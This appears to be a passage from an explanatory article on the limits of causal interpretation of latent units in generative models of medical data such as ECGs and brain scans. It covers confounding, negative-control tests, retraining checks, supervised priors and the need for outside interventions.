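Perturbing a unit changes the decoder's output, not the patient, so it cannot by itself establish what causes a patient's outcome. Raising the heart-rate unit shows what a faster heartbeat looks like, but not whether slowing a patient's heart with a drug would prolong their life. The illness that kills the patient may also cause the fast heart rate.

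The feature and the outcome can also share a cause. Patients with schizophrenia often take antipsychotic drugs, which may affect grey matter, so a map could show an effect of the drugs. Patlatzoglou and colleagues produced pictures of ageing and mortality risk by shifting many units together. Both show a wider QRS complex and a leftward turn of the heart's electrical axis, so part of the mortality picture may show an older heart.

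A unit can correlate with an outcome only because both correlate with something else, such as age, and a very small p-value does not rule this out. If the unit has a correlation of 0.5 with age, the outcome has a correlation of 0.4 with age, and nothing else connects them, the unit and the outcome will have a correlation of 0.2. With 5,000 patients, that is about 14 standard errors from zero.

### Checks that would strengthen a claim

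Researchers can first adjust for known common causes. Yeung and colleagues adjusted their disease and mortality analyses for age and sex, but they had no precise records of the medicines people were taking. Researchers can also test an outcome that should have no connection with the unit. Sieliwonczyk and colleagues used age for this test in their genetic analysis, since a person's genes do not determine their age. Only two of the 20 units had a genetic correlation with age above 0.3 in absolute value, whereas all 20 exceeded 0.3 with every standard ECG measurement.

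Genetic associations help establish the direction of cause and effect, because a heartbeat cannot change the variants a person inherited. But these associations do not prove that the feature causes a disease, because a variant might alter the ECG through one process and raise the risk of disease through another.

Retraining the model from a new random seed would also check the picture itself. If the new model has no matching unit, the association may be real, but the feature needs a different description. Data from another hospital would test both steps, provided the researchers fix the unit, the feature and the expected direction in advance. Otherwise, with 64 units to choose from, they could easily find another that seems to fit.

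Researchers can instead give some units a meaning before training. Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*, do this for scientific data, including simulated galaxies, when some of the underlying physical factors have been measured. For each example, the prior for a chosen unit is a narrow Gaussian centred on the measured value of one factor, and extra penalties discourage the other units from carrying the same information. The remaining units can represent everything else. Perturbing a chosen unit then shows how the output changes with a measured quantity, so researchers don't have to infer the unit's meaning from the output. The effect can still include other properties that vary with that quantity in the data.

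Only an intervention outside the model can test the causal claim directly. Researchers added interferon to the immune cells. They could disable a gene such as *TRIOBP* in heart cells and measure whether conduction changes as the traversal of unit 1 predicts. To test an ECG feature, they would need a treatment that changes it and a randomised trial that measures the outcome, and even then the treatment might affect the outcome in some other way. Nobody can assign people to have less grey matter, so the brain maps are best used to choose regions for studies that follow people from before they become ill.
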